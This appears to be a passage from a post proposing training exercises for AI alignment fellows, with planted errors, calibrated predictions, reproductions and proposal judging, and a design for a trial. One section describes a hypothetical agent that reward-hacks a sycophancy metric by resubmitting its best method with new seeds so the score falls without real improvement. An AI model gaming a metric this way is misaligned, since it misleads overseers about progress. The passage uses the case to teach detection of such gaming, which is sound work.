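Inserted targets helped students detect the common letter even without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that the targets work mainly by making people expect to find something. If so, the benefit may fade once the insertions stop, but the researchers did not measure detection after that point. A fellowship could follow the airports' example by planting an occasional error in fellows' ordinary work throughout the programme, with their consent. Somebody would have to reveal each error promptly and restore the original report, or a false result could end up in a real paper.

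Planting errors also has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting targets did no better than having two people examine every image. Asking a colleague to check an important result separately may work just as well.

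The airport data also help determine how many planted errors a fair test needs. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. A screener's detection rate became reasonably reliable after about 100 false threats, when reliability reached 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in ability. Screeners with higher scores were also better at catching testers who tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

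The reliability of a shorter or longer test follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and k is the new length divided by the old. If reports behaved like baggage, a test with 10 flawed reports would have k = 0.1 and a reliability of about 0.19, so four-fifths of the differences between trainees would be luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for a score with consequences for the individual. That would take about 170 flawed reports, more than most fellowships could prepare.

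### Finding where a run gamed its metric

Unlike planted errors, which are usually small and sit in one place, reward hacking often develops over many submissions, so researchers can recognise it only by following the run. For this exercise, the mentor supplies the log of a real run with every submission, score and message, but without the agent's final summary. Two experienced people should first read the log separately and agree on where the gaming began.

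The trainee first sees only the task and the metric, and spends ten minutes listing ways to raise the score without doing the research. They then read the submissions in order, without AI help, and mark the first one in which the agent was no longer trying to answer the question. They quote the lines that persuaded them and estimate how much of the improvement is real.

Suppose a run lowers the caving rate from 40% to 26% over 150 submissions. From submission 62 onwards, the agent only resubmits its best method with new seeds, and the rate falls from 31% to 26%. The mentor can score the trainee on two numbers:

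- how many submissions separate the trainee's mark from number 62;
- how far the trainee's estimate of the method's true caving rate is from the average of a few fresh runs.

The second number matters because a trainee could recognise the resubmissions and still believe the 26%.

Some of the logs should be clean, so that trainees have to tell lottery-farming from honest repeats with new seeds. If every log contained a cheat, trainees would learn to accuse every agent. After searching a log themselves, trainees can ask an AI model to search the same log and compare what each missed.

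### Predicting results before seeing them

This exercise uses experiments the trainee is running anyway. The agent saves its results to a file without reporting them. Before opening the file, the trainee writes down a prediction, an interval they think has an 80% chance of containing the result, and what a surprising result would mean. Writing down what a surprise would mean helps keep the trainee from getting good at forecasting a number that doesn't answer the research question.

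A scoring rule should discourage intervals that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow. One that does so for 80% intervals is

score = width + 10 × (distance by which the result falls outside)

where lower is better. If the caving rate turns out to be 38%, a trainee who predicted 30–36% scores 6 + 10 × 2, or 26 points. A cautious prediction of 26–42% scores 16, and a confident and correct one of 36–40% scores 4. Over many predictions, trainees get the best scores by giving the interval they really believe in.

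Trainees can also count how many of their 80% intervals contain the result, which should be 16 out of 20 on average. Someone whose intervals were right 80% of the time would get 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a count that low is a strong sign of overconfidence.

When a result falls far outside the interval, the trainee should look for a bug before an explanation. People can explain almost any number once they have seen it, and a written prediction makes it harder to pretend that they expected a caving rate of 2%. Each prediction takes only a couple of minutes, so this is the easiest of the five exercises to repeat hundreds of times.

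### Rebuilding a result without AI

The mentor chooses a small finished experiment and gives the trainee the written method and the data, but not the code or the result. Testing an existing model on 300 questions works better than training a new one, because it takes minutes of computing and leaves time to investigate. The trainee writes and debugs the code with documentation and web search but no AI. Debugging is included because the developers who learned least in Shen and Tamkin's experiment repeatedly had AI debug or verify their code.

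As they work, the trainee lists every choice the written method leaves open, such as whether the objection comes straight after the first answer, whether "I may be wrong, but it's Canberra" counts as caving, and how long a reply can be before the script cuts it off. They then compare their number with the original one.

The trainee uses the run-to-run spread to judge whether the two numbers agree. If each number is the average of five runs with the same spread as in the sycophancy example, a gap of more than about 5 points (two standard errors) needs an explanation. The trainee first looks for one in their own code and list of choices, and opens the agent's code only after writing down a guess at the cause.

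The score has three parts: whether the numbers agree or the trainee found out why they don't, how many of the open choices the trainee noticed, and whether their guess was right. Failing to reproduce the result can be the most useful outcome, because the trainee then has to trace a believable wrong number to its source. An experienced colleague should do the exercise first to check that the method contains enough information to succeed.

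A fellow with ten weeks for a whole project would probably have time for this only once or twice, so the experiment should be one their own project relies on.

### Judging proposals alone, then in pairs

Someone who can't tell whether a proposed experiment would answer its question will also struggle to tell whether a finished one did. For this exercise, the mentor collects 15 pairs of proposals. In each pair, at least two experienced researchers, rating separately, strongly preferred the same proposal and ideally wrote down their reasons.

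Each trainee first chooses alone and gives a reason and a confidence rating. Trainees then discuss their choices in pairs for a few minutes per comparison and privately choose again. The mentor reveals the experts' preferences and reasons only after this second choice.

The mentor scores both rounds and counts the answers that changed. A trainee who gets 9 right alone and 10 after discussion may have corrected one mistake, or corrected four and introduced three. In the second case, the trainee is probably following whoever sounds surer and needs practice at asking a partner for reasons. Discussion does not automatically improve answers, since it did not raise overall agreement between the researchers in TASTE.

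This exercise gives the weakest feedback of the five. Someone guessing at random would get 10 or more of the 15 right about 15% of the time, and the experts may all make the same mistake. The mentor could include a few proposals that somebody later carried out, so that trainees can compare their own judgments and the experts' with the actual results.

### What MATS and ARENA do now

Fellowships already assess some of these abilities, mostly when choosing whom to admit. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which applicants to its summer 2026 programme evaluated a hypothetical research direction called the "nanobot scenario". About 394 of some 600 applicants at that stage took it. They received a score and a rating from below to above expectations, with a separate label, "Cheated", for people who had misused AI tools. A fellowship could use a similar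 test for training by telling people what they had missed.

Once fellows arrive, their mentors give them most of their feedback. In its autumn 2026 programme, MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, and research managers also help fellows plan their work. An hour a week leaves mentors little time to prepare planted errors, so it would make sense for the programme to prepare one set for all its fellows.

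ARENA teaches more through exercises. Its most recent course ran for five weeks from 25 May 2026, according to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*. The *ARENA 8.0 Call for Applicants* says participants spend most of the early days programming in pairs on structured exercises. *New ARENA material* adds a guided replication of published results on "AI psychosis", in which chatbots encourage users' delusions. This comes closest to rebuilding a result from its written method, though many of the choices that trainees would otherwise have to notice are made for them.

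In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a research manager at MATS who was once an ARENA participant and teaching assistant argues that the course teaches the wrong skills. Its exercises are small and self-contained, whereas safety research involves coding with language models, designing experiments and exercising taste. The proposal is to replace much of the teaching with short research projects. Projects would offer more realistic practice, but small exercises have known answers, so participants can get immediate feedback. Asking participants to find errors planted in a realistic report could provide both.

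None of these descriptions mentions planted errors or scored practice in reading agents' logs. The Anthropic Fellows Program doesn't appear to have published any such exercise either, although it may well run some that it doesn't publish.

### A trial with fellows

No published trial seems to have tested any of the five exercises on alignment trainees, either. A fellowship could test the planted-error exercise with fairly few resources by randomly dividing its fellows into two groups. Over the first month, one group would do eight two-hour sessions with planted errors, which the mentor would choose to match each fellow's past misses. The other group would spend the same time discussing agents' reports with a mentor, without planted errors or scores. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the exercise rather than the extra hours of reading.

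Both groups would take a test at the start, at the end of the month and six months later. Each test would have 80 short items, half of them flawed, and would take about seven hours at five minutes an item. Several features would avoid problems in the earlier studies:

- Fellows would take three versions of the test in different orders. Schroter's reviewers all read the same papers in the same order, so it is unclear why the control group found more errors in the third paper than in the second.
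- Half of the flawed items would contain kinds of error that nobody had practised, because Becker's students improved only at finding what the researchers had inserted.
- Some of the errors would be real ones that auditors had found in agents' reports, in case planted errors look artificial.
- The fellowship would pay people to take the last test. The reviewers who dropped out of Schroter's trial had found fewer errors at the start than those who stayed, 2.11 compared with 2.67.

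The main result would be the difference in d′, with H and F reported separately. For a more realistic measure, the fellowship could also plant errors in about 5% of the reports that fellows review in their ordinary work, again with their consent.

One cohort would probably be too small. If tests using reports are as reliable as tests using baggage images, a test with 40 flawed items would have a reliability of about 0.48, so an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations in true ability would appear as about 0.35 in the scores. Two cohorts the size of MATS's, with 120 fellows in each group, would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

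If fellows improved only on the kinds of error they had practised, a written checklist might work as well with less effort. If they improved but lost the gain within six months, a fellowship could plant errors every month instead of running a course. If they flagged more reports, both flawed and sound, with no change in d′, the exercise would only have made them more suspicious.
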